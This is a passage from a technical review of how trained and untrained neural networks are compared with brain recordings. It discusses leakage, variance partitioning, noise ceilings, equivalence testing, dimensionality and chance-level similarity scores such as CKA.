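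A similar explanation works for the Fedorenko electrodes, where activity changes systematically over the course of a sentence. Nine features describing a word's position accounted for the untrained network's score, and after correction, adding the network did not significantly improve the explanation of any electrode's activity. These results weaken the argument that untrained scores are evidence of a brain-like architecture, because a word counter preserves the same length and position information as the transformer.

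### What the trained network adds

Feghhi and colleagues then tried to account for trained GPT2-XL in the same way, adding more complex features one set at a time. The table shows how much of the variance explained by the trained network each combination also explained in the two Pereira experiments:

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
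| + one fixed vector per content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + separate vectors for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The largest increase comes from the fixed word vectors, which a model has to learn from text. So on this dataset, training mostly adds information about individual words, and the trained network's ability to interpret words in context contributes little. Feghhi and colleagues caution that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

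Evidence from other trained models is mixed on whether context improves predictions of brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed fMRI data from people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Vectors from BERT, a transformer that takes context into account, did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word vectors, although they explained some additional variance.

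Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, found that context contributes to brain scores in two regions. They compared GPT-2 models reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* with the same models reading its words in scrambled order. Scrambling leaves the individual words unchanged, so any loss of brain score must come from something else. They then fine-tuned the models on other parts of the chapter and chose versions whose next-word prediction worsened about as much under scrambling as the original models' did. In the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, scrambling still lowered the fine-tuned models' brain scores more than the original models'. If brain scores rise linearly with next-word prediction, as the comparison assumes, these regions reflect information about combinations of words. Averaging over a whole brain network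 might hide this effect.

### A shallow untrained network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for untrained language networks in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*. They built a transformer block piece by piece, with random weights throughout, and kept the components that raised the brain score. The resulting network, SUMA, normalises the token vectors and passes them twice through the same attention layer, which mixes information from different tokens. They selected the 4,096 units in each network that responded most strongly to sentences relative to nonsense words, much as neuroscientists locate the brain's language network.

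They designed SUMA using the Pereira, Blank and Fedorenko data, then tested it on two further fMRI datasets. In the Tuckute dataset, five people read 1,000 separate six-word sentences. In the Wehbe dataset, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. The table shows raw correlations, with the trained score first and the untrained score second:

| Dataset | GPT2-Small | GPT2-XL | LLaMA-2-7B | SUMA (untrained only) |
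|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Blank | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Fedorenko | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Tuckute | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Wehbe | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.15 | 0.21 |

SUMA beats every trained network in the table on four of the five datasets. On Blank, however, its score of 0.44 is more than two and a half times the estimated reliability of the data, 0.16. AlKhamissi and colleagues think such estimates are too low, because they are made by predicting one person's noisy data from other people's noisy data. Leakage could also produce a score this high. The network's input for each Blank scan was the text heard during the last 32 scans, so the inputs for neighbouring scans overlap almost completely. The activity of a network that mixes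 all those tokens changes slowly over time, as the brain signal does. If the ten cross-validation splits separated neighbouring scans into training and test data, this shared slowness alone could give a good prediction.

The Tuckute dataset largely avoids this problem because its sentences were unrelated, each participant saw them in a random order, and the researchers averaged responses over participants. It is also the only one of the five datasets on which training clearly improved the scores of all six standard networks that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, and the only one on which SUMA scored below all the trained networks.

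AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the test with sentence length and position on the Pereira dataset, and these features predicted only a small part of the variance that SUMA explained. Feghhi and colleagues' explanation may therefore not cover every untrained network. This is compatible with the result for untrained GPT2-XL, since the networks and methods differ. Repeating the SUMA comparison with contiguous splits would show how much of SUMA's extra score comes from leakage.

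The experiments with individual components confirm part of Schrimpf and colleagues' speculation. The vector of a sentence's last token alone scored close to zero, whereas a plain average over all tokens did almost as well as attention. The tokeniser also mattered. It breaks rare words into more pieces than common ones, so the number of tokens in a sentence partly reflects how rare its words are, a real linguistic property to which human readers are sensitive. Because the tokeniser is built from the statistics of a text corpus, even a network with random weights starts with some information learned from language.

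AlKhamissi and colleagues also ran SUMA on random tokens instead of the original text. With CKA, the random tokens sometimes gave the highest score. Only the correlation from the fitted regression behaved as expected across the networks, although on the Fedorenko dataset random tokens still gave untrained networks a high score.

Random features can also help with processing language. When AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a single transformer block on top of SUMA's selected units, it reached a perplexity of 22.17 on held-out text, compared with 60.26 for a block that received random token vectors directly. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the next token. With two trained blocks, the perplexity was 16.51 with SUMA's units and 20.22 without them. The random attention layer evidently makes information about context easier for a trained readout to use, but training can provide much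 of the same benefit.

### How scores change during training

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, through 34 checkpoints from random weights to the end of training. They held out whole stories or topics for testing. Brain scores rose early in training and then levelled off at about the time the models mastered grammar. World knowledge and reasoning kept improving afterwards but were less closely related to the brain scores. Larger models did not reliably score higher once each model contributed the same number of units.

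The result suggests that the language network mainly represents linguistic form. But many things improve early in training, including the word vectors, so the match in timing doesn't show that grammar itself raises the score. In the feature comparison by Feghhi and colleagues, grammatical structure added little beyond word vectors, which is a reason for caution.

The study also compared six small untrained architectures. Those that combined information across tokens scored higher than those that used only the last token. Among transformers, the version that adds a position vector to each token scored higher than one that encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues see this as evidence that integrating words over time is important for brain-like representations. One would also expect these results if the untrained score depends on sentence length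 and position. Holding out topics doesn't remove these properties, because every topic has first and second sentences, and short and long ones.

### Repeated words in an audiobook

An untrained network can benefit from different information when the kind of stimulus changes. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) used fMRI data from 51 people who listened to *The Little Prince*. They compared GloVe, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), GPT-2 and BERT, and trained their own versions on the same text with the same vocabulary size. The recordings came in nine runs of about ten minutes, and each test used a run left out of fitting, so neighbouring scans could not be split between the fitting and test data.

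All the untrained models predicted brain activity better than chance. The untrained LSTM and a set of random word vectors did best, both with an average correlation of about 0.063 in the most reliable voxels. Four-layer BERT scored 0.007 lower than the LSTM, and four-layer GPT-2 scored 0.016 lower. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that most of these scores come from repeated words. The random vector for "the" is the same every time the word occurs, so if the brain responds similarly each time, a regression can learn that response in one run and apply it in another. An untrained transformer mixes in the surrounding words, so its vectors for two occurrences of "the" are less alike.

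This seems to conflict with Schrimpf and colleagues' control, in which random word vectors scored below 15% of the ceiling. The results may differ because the analyses combine words differently. Pasquiou and colleagues blended the vectors of all the words heard over several seconds to match the slow blood response, so their analysis did the mixing that an untrained transformer would otherwise do. Feghhi and colleagues also added up the vectors within each sentence. In the first Pereira experiment, the best layer for six of their ten untrained networks was the input layer, before any transformer block.

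Training raised every architecture's brain score, by 0.015 for GloVe, 0.031 for the LSTM, 0.045 for GPT-2 and 0.044 for BERT. The untrained transformers scored lower than the untrained LSTM but gained more from training. Models that were better at next-word prediction did not reliably have higher brain scores, contrary to what Schrimpf and colleagues had found. The LSTMs were worse at prediction than GPT-2 but had a higher average brain score.

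Pasquiou and colleagues also mapped the 10% of voxels that each untrained model predicted best and the 10% where training improved prediction most. The LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT shared 79% of the best-predicted voxels and 75% of the most-improved ones. The two resulting sets overlapped by only 18%, so they are mostly different, although unrelated sets of this size would overlap by less than 10%. Some separation is expected, because the gain is the trained score minus the untrained score.

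The regions with the greatest gains from training lie around the edge of the core language areas and include the angular gyrus. In many of these regions, a trained LSTM, which uses context, also outperformed GloVe, which does not. A map of the gain is more informative than a whole-brain average, which would combine regions where the untrained network already does well with regions where training matters most.

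### English and code as training data

*Illusions of alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi et al., 2025) extends the critique, attributing apparent matches between models and brains to unreliable methods and to variables that earlier studies did not control for.

To measure what the training text adds, Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2-small, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, functions in the programming language C, and the same functions as assembly code and as machine code. Three further copies kept their random weights. All 28 had the same architecture and tokeniser. Parra averaged each network's score over its 12 layers, which avoids choosing a favourable layer, and kept passages and stories together when splitting the data. The scores are raw correlations:

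| Dataset | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on code scored close to the random networks. Models trained on English scored significantly higher than those trained on code on the Pereira and Tuckute datasets, but not on Blank or Fedorenko. Because the architecture, tokeniser and fitted regression produce nearly the same score without training, a positive score from a code-trained model is little evidence that code and language share an abstract structure with the brain.

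None of the comparisons with random weights was significant after correction for the twelve tests, including the English advantage of 0.057 on Pereira. This is mostly because there were only three random networks, which give a rough estimate of the average and its variability. Every English-trained network still beat every random one on both Pereira and Tuckute. The 20 code-trained networks serve as a second control. They went through the same training procedure, which changed the scale and arrangement of their weights, but they gained almost nothing, so training in general can't explain the English advantage.

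Length in words and position cannot explain the Tuckute scores, because every sentence in that dataset has six words and stands alone. The random networks still reached 84% of the English-trained score. The number of tokens can still vary, because the tokeniser splits some words into several pieces, so the random networks' activity may have reflected word rarity. Activity at the final token, which Parra used, also carries some information about which word or punctuation mark ended the sentence.

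It is less clear what the models learned from English. Parra also replaced each content word in the stories with an invented word, using the same replacement throughout. Models trained on this text scored 0.115 on Pereira, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the original, and the difference was not significant. The models therefore seem able to reach this score without having seen the content words used in the brain experiment. Scrambling the word order within sentences, or exchanging words of the same grammatical class, didn't clearly lower the score either. These results are hard to reconcile with the large contribution of fixed word vectors that Feghhi and colleagues found, although the models in this experiment were much smaller than GPT2-XL and each condition had only three seeds.

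The token vectors seem to affect the scores. Retraining only these vectors on English raised the code models' Pereira scores by 0.028 on average, while the same amount of additional training on code raised them by 0.002. Copying all 12 English-trained layers into a code model without the matching vectors gave no improvement, apparently because the layers work only with the kind of input they were trained to process.

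RSA gave a similar result on the 243 Pereira sentences. The English-trained models' dissimilarities had a correlation of 0.14 with the brain's, about twice that of the random models and those trained on machine code. But on the 384 Pereira sentences and on Fedorenko, the models trained on machine code had the highest RSA scores. So the clearest evidence for learned structure depends on the dataset, even when the architecture and analysis stay the same.

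### Speech

Speech models take sound as input, so an untrained one can preserve loudness, pitch and timing, much as an untrained image network preserves local contrast. Millet and King tested this with fMRI data from 102 Dutch speakers listening to unrelated sentences. Their network had three convolutional layers, a recurrent layer and then a fully connected layer. They compared it with mel filterbanks, a standard measure of a sound's energy in each frequency band over time that roughly imitates the ear's output.

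Millet and King also guarded against leakage. They removed the linear drift from each group of five sentences separately, then kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

Adding the random network's layers to the mel filterbanks improved the prediction of brain activity. The first layers helped most in and around the primary auditory cortex, whereas the deepest layers helped in more widely distributed areas. Millet and King conclude that the architecture alone reproduces part of the brain's auditory hierarchy. But the comparison favours the network, because it adds many non-linear features to filterbanks that the regression can otherwise use only linearly. Later layers also combine sound over longer periods, which may be enough to make them predict slower-responding areas better. Comparing the network with a random one that has as many features and the same time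 window, but no convolutional structure, would test whether the architecture itself matters.

Training on Dutch speech improved the scores of every layer except the first. This resembles the pattern in vision, where training matters more at later stages. The trained networks had a high word error rate (59% for Dutch), so better speech recognisers might show a larger gain.

Millet and King also varied what the networks learned but kept the architecture the same. Networks trained on English predicted the Dutch listeners' brain activity about as well as those trained on Dutch, and both did better than networks trained on Bengali, whose speech sounds are less similar to those of Dutch. Networks trained to classify everyday sounds did better than the Dutch and English ones in the primary and secondary auditory cortex, but worse than the Dutch ones in the temporoparietal junction, an area involved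 in later stages of speech processing. The architecture can't explain these differences, and they make it unlikely that training helps only by changing the weights in some general way.

All these results come from one architecture. Tuckute and colleagues (2023) compared a broader set of audio models and found that many, but not all, capture brain responses and have stages that correspond to brain regions. A score from an untrained speech network is therefore a baseline for that architecture, and other audio models need their own.

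## What a tie between trained and untrained scores shows

Suppose a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture each explain 20% of the variance in a brain region's responses. The untrained network reached 20% without learning anything, so the trained network's score is no evidence that the analysis measured learned structure. The claim that the network and the brain learned similar things would need other evidence.

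A trained network may have learned brain-like structure even if its score ties with an untrained network's. The two networks may predict different parts of the signal, or noise may hide a real gap between them. The stimuli may also leave out whatever the trained network learned about. For example, knowledge of object categories can't raise the score much if every picture shows a texture.

A score can also miss a known learned difference between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one group, an extra training penalty pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The CKA between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks, and RSA scores did not differ significantly either. But the specialised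 networks classified fewer heavily blurred digits correctly (28.2% against 31.8%), and their units were organised differently.

### Splitting the explained variance

To find out whether two networks predict the same part of the signal, a researcher fits three regressions: one on the trained network's features, one on the untrained network's, and one on both sets together. If *R*²_T, *R*²_U and *R*²_TU are the held-out scores, then

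$$\text{trained only} = R^2_{TU} - R^2_U$$

$$\text{untrained only} = R^2_{TU} - R^2_T$$

$$\text{shared} = R^2_T + R^2_U - R^2_{TU}$$

This is variance partitioning. Two invented cases show how differently it can turn out when the separate scores tie:

| Variance explained | Complete overlap | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Untrained network alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
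| Both together | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Trained only | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Untrained only | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Shared | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The trained network predicts nothing that the untrained one misses if their predictions overlap completely. With partial overlap, the untrained network misses 60% of what the trained one predicts, and comparing total scores would not show this.

The trained network's unique share of 0.12 does not necessarily come from training, though. Two untrained networks with different seeds have different random features, so together they may also explain more than either does alone. The right comparison is with what a second untrained network adds to the first. If it also adds 0.12, the trained network's unique share is no evidence of learning. If it adds only 0.03, most of the 0.12 probably comes from training.

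The calculation can also fail when data are limited, because a joint model may fit noise in useless features instead of ignoring them. It can then score below a model that uses only some of its features, which makes the unique share of the remaining features negative. This is why Leutenegger could not say what networks add to luminance and contrast in V1. A more careful search for the penalties reduced the joint model's shortfall but did not remove it.

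*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* points out that two models can hold the information in different forms even when their predictions agree on every image. One may have a single unit that follows a neuron closely, while the other needs a weighted sum of thousands of units. The study therefore limited how many units the regression could use, and trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from their random-weight versions when the limit was very low. If a tie disappears under such a limit, the unrestricted regression had been compensating for the untrained network's lack of suitable units.

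### How noise shrinks a gap

Reliability, as a share, is the part of the variance in a measurement that repeats when the stimulus does. If the noise is unrelated to the stimulus, a model's observed correlation with the data is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

where the true correlation is the one the model would have with noise-free responses. Suppose one network has a true correlation of 0.6 with a voxel and another has 0.5. The table shows what a researcher would observe and how likely a standard two-sided test at the 5% level is to detect the difference. This probability is the test's power. The calculation assumes that the two networks' predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

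| Reliability | Observed correlations | Power with 515 images | Images needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 82% | 490 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 and 0.35 | 43% | 1,280 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 and 0.16 | 11% | 7,550 |

At a reliability of 0.1, about nine in ten studies with 515 images would find no significant difference between these networks. Noise also makes the regression weights worse, an effect not included in the table. Averaging over 500 voxels helps, but less than running 500 independent experiments would, because the voxels share the same images and some of the same noise.

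Repeating each image raises reliability. If one presentation has a reliability of 0.1, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.5. But showing 1,280 images nine times each requires about 11,500 presentations, while a design that shows each image only once requires 7,550. In this example, showing new images would use scanner time better than repeating old ones.

### Why dividing by the noise ceiling does not help

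For RSA in V1, Leutenegger found a noise-ceiling lower bound of 0.051 for the 720 THINGS images, each shown once. For the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), the bound was 0.269 with single presentations and 0.516 with three presentations averaged. A difference of 0.01 between two networks' scores is about a fifth of the THINGS bound and a fiftieth of the higher NSD bound.

In the voxel example, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, 0.316. Dividing by it recovers the true correlations on average (0.19/0.316 is 0.6 and 0.16/0.316 is 0.5), but it enlarges the gap between them and the standard error of that gap by the same factor. With 515 images, the observed gap grows from about 0.03 to 0.10 and its standard error from about 0.04 to 0.14, so the test is no more likely to detect the gap.

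The ceiling is also an estimate. In the THINGS analysis that first favoured the untrained network, that network scored 0.053, or 104% of the ceiling's lower bound, but this doesn't make it a perfect model of V1. With three people, the bound comes from comparing each person's RDM with the average of only two others, which is a noisy standard. The 95% interval for the bound runs from 0.039 to 0.064, and across that interval 0.053 ranges from 136% to 83% of the bound. Leutenegger concludes that the THINGS data can't show how close the networks come to the ceiling.

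A score can rise relative to its ceiling because the ceiling has fallen. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) trained networks on EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) with a penalty meant to make different people's representations more alike. As they increased the penalty, the agreement score fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but its ceiling fell by 0.074, so the gap between them shrank by 0.057. This problem can affect comparisons between brain regions or datasets, but it can't change the order of a trained and an untrained network tested on the same voxels, because they share one ceiling.

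### How to demonstrate equality

A non-significant difference means only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be equally compatible with a large one. Notaro and colleagues are careful not to claim equivalence when they compare four methods of decoding imagined movements. The methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.017 on two datasets and 0.036 on the third, but some of the differences were significant.

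To support a claim of equality, a researcher can use an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests two hypotheses with one-sided tests. One is that the trained network leads by at least the margin, and the other is that the untrained network does. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, the scores are equivalent within the margin. This is usually the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

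The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin would make any two networks count as equivalent. The margin should also have a scientific justification. One option is to use the typical gap in score between two copies of the same network trained from different seeds.

Leutenegger's RSA results show that tests of significance and equivalence can lead to different conclusions. He did not set an equivalence margin, so this example uses 10% of the lower bound of the noise ceiling. In THINGS, after he centred the voxels over the 720 images, the untrained network led by 0.0046, with a 95% interval from −0.0034 to 0.0125, or −7% to 25% of the bound. The difference is not significant, but the networks do not count as equivalent either, because the interval extends beyond the 10% margin. In NSD, with three presentations averaged and the standard normalisation,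 the trained network led by 0.017, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.030, or 0.4% to 6% of the bound. This difference is significant, but the networks count as equivalent because the whole interval is within the margin.

Showing that two scores are equal usually takes more data than showing that they differ. Suppose two networks both have a true correlation of 0.55 with a voxel, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of showing that the correlations differ by less than 0.05. Under the same assumptions as before, the researcher needs about 5,600 images at a reliability of 0.5 and about 33,000 at 0.1. Few brain datasets are that large, so many reported ties are inconclusive.

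The number of networks matters as well as the number of images. Leutenegger planned his regression analysis around five pairs of trained and untrained copies and a test that flips the sign of each pair's difference. Five signs allow 32 combinations, so even when all five differences have the same sign, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% level. He used a one-sided test for an untrained lead, and calculated in advance that it could detect a lead of 0.014. His earlier work had reported a lead of 0.044. When the new analysis found none, he labelled the outcome "The effect disappears", as his rule required. He notes that this is not an equivalence test. The analysis could have detected a lead as large as the earlier one, but it doesn't establish how close the trained and untrained networks are.

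### What a trained advantage shows

If the trained network reliably scores higher than the untrained one under the same analysis, training raised the score. But training changes many things at once, including the scale of the activity, the number of directions in which it varies strongly and the features that individual units respond to. A higher score doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

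In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) fitted the usual regression to recordings from macaque IT, made while the animals looked at objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. They then tested it on 168 pairs of images. In the altered condition, the network received the same object in the same pose as the monkey had seen, but on a different background. The variance explained fell by more than half for all four networks tested. Much of the score therefore came from the backgrounds, although researchers use this benchmark to measure object recognition. Repeating the swap with untrained networks would show how much of the gain from training depends on the objects.

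A high similarity score does not guarantee that a network represents the information the brain needs for its task. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted artificial data directly to maximise their similarity to neural recordings. The adjusted data could score high without encoding task-relevant information as the neurons did. The problem was especially severe for CKA and also affected some forms of cross-validated, regularised regression.

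Researchers can narrow down the explanation by keeping the architecture fixed and varying what the network learns. For instance, Parra compared copies of GPT-2 trained on English and on code, which ruled out the possibility that any training at all would have raised the scores. Researchers can also test how well a model can be used to control neurons, by generating images that the model predicts will drive a neuron in a certain way and showing them to the animal. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that models that accurately predict responses to natural images differ dramatically on this test. It might therefore easily distinguish two networks with tied brain scores.

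### Does regression reward dimensionality?

One objection applies to ties and trained advantages alike. A regression has more to work with if a network's activity varies in many independent directions, so the score may reflect the number of directions more than their resemblance to the brain's. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this number as effective dimensionality:

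$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here λᵢ is the variance of a layer's activity along its *i*-th principal component, the direction with the *i*-th largest variance. Four equal variances give an ED of 4. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction.

Across 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, layers with higher effective dimensionality (ED) predicted macaque IT better. The relation also held among untrained networks, and among networks compared at the same layer, where the number of units is identical. Trained networks had higher ED than untrained ones, so some of their advantage could come from dimensionality. Simulations by Elmoznino and Bonner strengthen this concern, because in their theory high-dimensional networks should generally predict the brain better even if the brain's own representation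 has few dimensions.

In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) use evidence of this kind to argue that by selecting models for their regression scores, the field has mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

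Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, offer a way to test the objection. They split a layer's activity into patterns across the stimuli, ordered by strength, and write the prediction error as

$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i$$

*W*ᵢ is the share of the brain's response that follows pattern *i*. *E*ᵢ is roughly the fraction of that share that the regression fails to predict. *E*ᵢ is smaller for strong patterns and for larger training sets. Suppose the regression misses 10% of the response that follows strong patterns and 90% of the response that follows weak ones. If 70% of the brain's response follows a network's strong patterns, the error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.34. If only 30% does, the error is 0.66. Training could lower the error by making more patterns strong, which raises dimensionality, or by bringing the strong patterns closer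 to the brain's response, which improves alignment.

Canatar and colleagues separated the effects of alignment and dimensionality in ResNet-50 by combining the trained network's pattern strengths with the random network's response shares, and vice versa. For macaque IT, the trained network's shares gave a lower error with either set of strengths. Swapping the strengths made little difference, even though the random network's strengths fell off much faster. In this case, the gain from training came from alignment rather than dimensionality.

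The same study found that ED predicted error poorly across its 32 networks. This seems to contradict Elmoznino and Bonner, but they averaged each filter's output over the whole image before computing ED, while Canatar and colleagues used every unit separately. Elmoznino and Bonner also warn against comparing ED across very different architectures, and Canatar and colleagues included vision transformers. Their comparison of trained and random weights covered one architecture, the theory assumes noise-free responses, and they used a tiny ridge penalty throughout. A larger penalty suppresses weak patterns more, so the patterns' strengths might then matter more.

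The objection applies to RSA as well as to flexible regression, because Elmoznino and Bonner found the same relation with RSA, which has no fitted weights. High dimensionality may be one of the useful things that training produces, since networks with a higher ED in their experiments were better at learning new object categories from 50 examples each. But a network can have a high ED without sharing any particular feature with the brain. The very wide untrained networks that Kazemian and colleagues built may score well because their ED is high. A trained network that beats an untrained one of equal ED would be better evidence of brain-like features than one that beats a standard untrained network.

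Other researchers want to restrict the mapping itself. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes the concern that linear regression's relative flexibility makes it worse at distinguishing the brain's actual mechanism from alternatives. Requiring each model unit to match one neuron would be too strict, since even two animals of the same species differ at that level. The study looks for a mapping that is stricter than linear regression but looser than one-to-one matching.

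### Are untrained networks a fair comparison?

Another argument holds that alignment is informative mainly among models that can solve a hard task. Many networks can tell a bright picture from a dark one, but far fewer of the same size can name a thousand kinds of object in any pose and lighting. Two networks that succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to resemble each other. Cao and Yamins called this inverse relation between a task's difficulty and the variety of its solutions contravariance. If the brain also solves the task, the same reasoning gives some reason to expect a trained network that solves it to resemble the brain.

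*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this informal idea into theorems. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from scale. Suppose two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and solving the task requires at least 80 of the first layer's 100 units to switch on and off in ways that affect the next layer. Then at least 80% of the units must match. A ReLU unit's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove that kink, so the two networks must have their kinks in the same places. Another theorem shows that in minimal networks, which have no redundant units, alignment at the last layer almost always forces alignment at the earlier ones.

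Yamins and Nayebi exclude networks with random filters and poor task performance from the argument. A defender of brain scores could therefore dismiss a tie with an untrained network as irrelevant, because the untrained network can't do the task.

The gap in this defence is that if a network that fails the task scores equally well, the brain score adds no evidence that the trained network resembles the brain. Leaving untrained networks out of the comparison would only hide this problem. Task performance already separates the trained network from the untrained one without any brain data. If contravariance is right, that performance is a reason to expect some resemblance to the brain, even when the brain scores tie.

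The theorems also require conditions that current comparisons may not meet. When alignment is imperfect, the guaranteed share of matching units falls with the square of the mismatch, and a large enough mismatch leaves no guarantee. In the IT data of Storrs and colleagues, trained networks accounted for only about half of the explainable variance even after fitting, which is far from near-perfect alignment. Yamins and Nayebi say that future work must establish whether brains and artificial networks are minimal in the required sense.

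They also reply to the dimensionality objection by arguing that high dimensionality alone can't explain why early layers of trained networks tend to match early brain areas and late layers tend to match late ones. This reply is weaker to the extent that untrained networks show the same order, and Millet and King's random speech network showed part of it.

The theory predicts that, among models that solve hard tasks, ridge regression scores will follow the models' behaviour more closely than RSA or CKA scores do, because RSA and CKA also respond to differences that don't matter for the task, such as duplicated units. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the many models in that study with random filters and low performance. Repeating the comparison with only high-performing models would test that explanation.

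## Similarity scores between AI models

Comparisons between two artificial networks involve no scanner noise, but a similarity score can still be high for reasons unrelated to learning. With a limited number of inputs, even unrelated activations agree slightly by chance. Two networks that process the same inputs also share some structure even if their weights are random, and correcting the score for chance agreement does not remove this structure.

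### Chance agreement and width

Take one unit from each of two unrelated networks, and suppose both units have a variance of 1. Over *n* inputs, their sample covariance averages zero, but its square averages 1/(*n* − 1). The numerator of linear CKA adds up these squares over every pair of units. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the expected total for networks with *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ units as

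$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where *C* is the table of sample covariances and the units within each network are uncorrelated. With 1,000 units in each network and 1,001 inputs, the total is 1,000 × 1,000/1,000, or 1,000, although every true covariance is zero.

CKA then divides by the size of each network's own covariances. If the activations are Gaussian and both networks have *d* units, the result is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

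Another common score is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, or neighbour overlap. For each of *n* inputs, the analyst finds the *k* other inputs that each network represents most similarly to it, then computes the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. The score is the average share over all inputs. If the networks are unrelated, a neighbour in one has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other, so this is the expected score whatever the networks' width. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, it is 0.01.

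The table shows what two unrelated networks would score on average with 1,001 inputs:

| Units in each network | Sum of squared covariances | Linear CKA | Overlap of 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The CKA values assume that activity varies equally in all directions. In most real layers a few directions dominate, so the effective dimensionality replaces *d*. A layer with 4,000 units but an effective dimensionality of 50 would have a chance CKA of about 0.05. The inflation is therefore hard to guess from a model's size alone, but it can make larger models look more alike even when they have nothing in common.

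Debiased CKA corrects this by leaving out the diagonal entries of *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, the tables of similarities between inputs. Each diagonal entry is an input's similarity to itself, and these entries are large and positive in both tables even when the networks are unrelated. Debiased CKA also adjusts the remaining terms so that its numerator averages zero for unrelated activations.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

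Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 scores to choose from. Gröger and colleagues show that for *M* pairs of layers from unrelated models, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and *C* is a constant. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 16,384 about four. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but it still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of simulated models with pure noise, models with 128 layers reached a higher maximum CKA than models with two.

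Large models are usually both wider and deeper than small ones. Greater width raises the score each pair of layers would get by chance, and greater depth means there are more pairs to search. Debiased CKA corrects only for the effect of width.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation null. They shuffle the order of the inputs in one model 200 times and sort the resulting scores together with the original one. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the 191st of these 201 scores is the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

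$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

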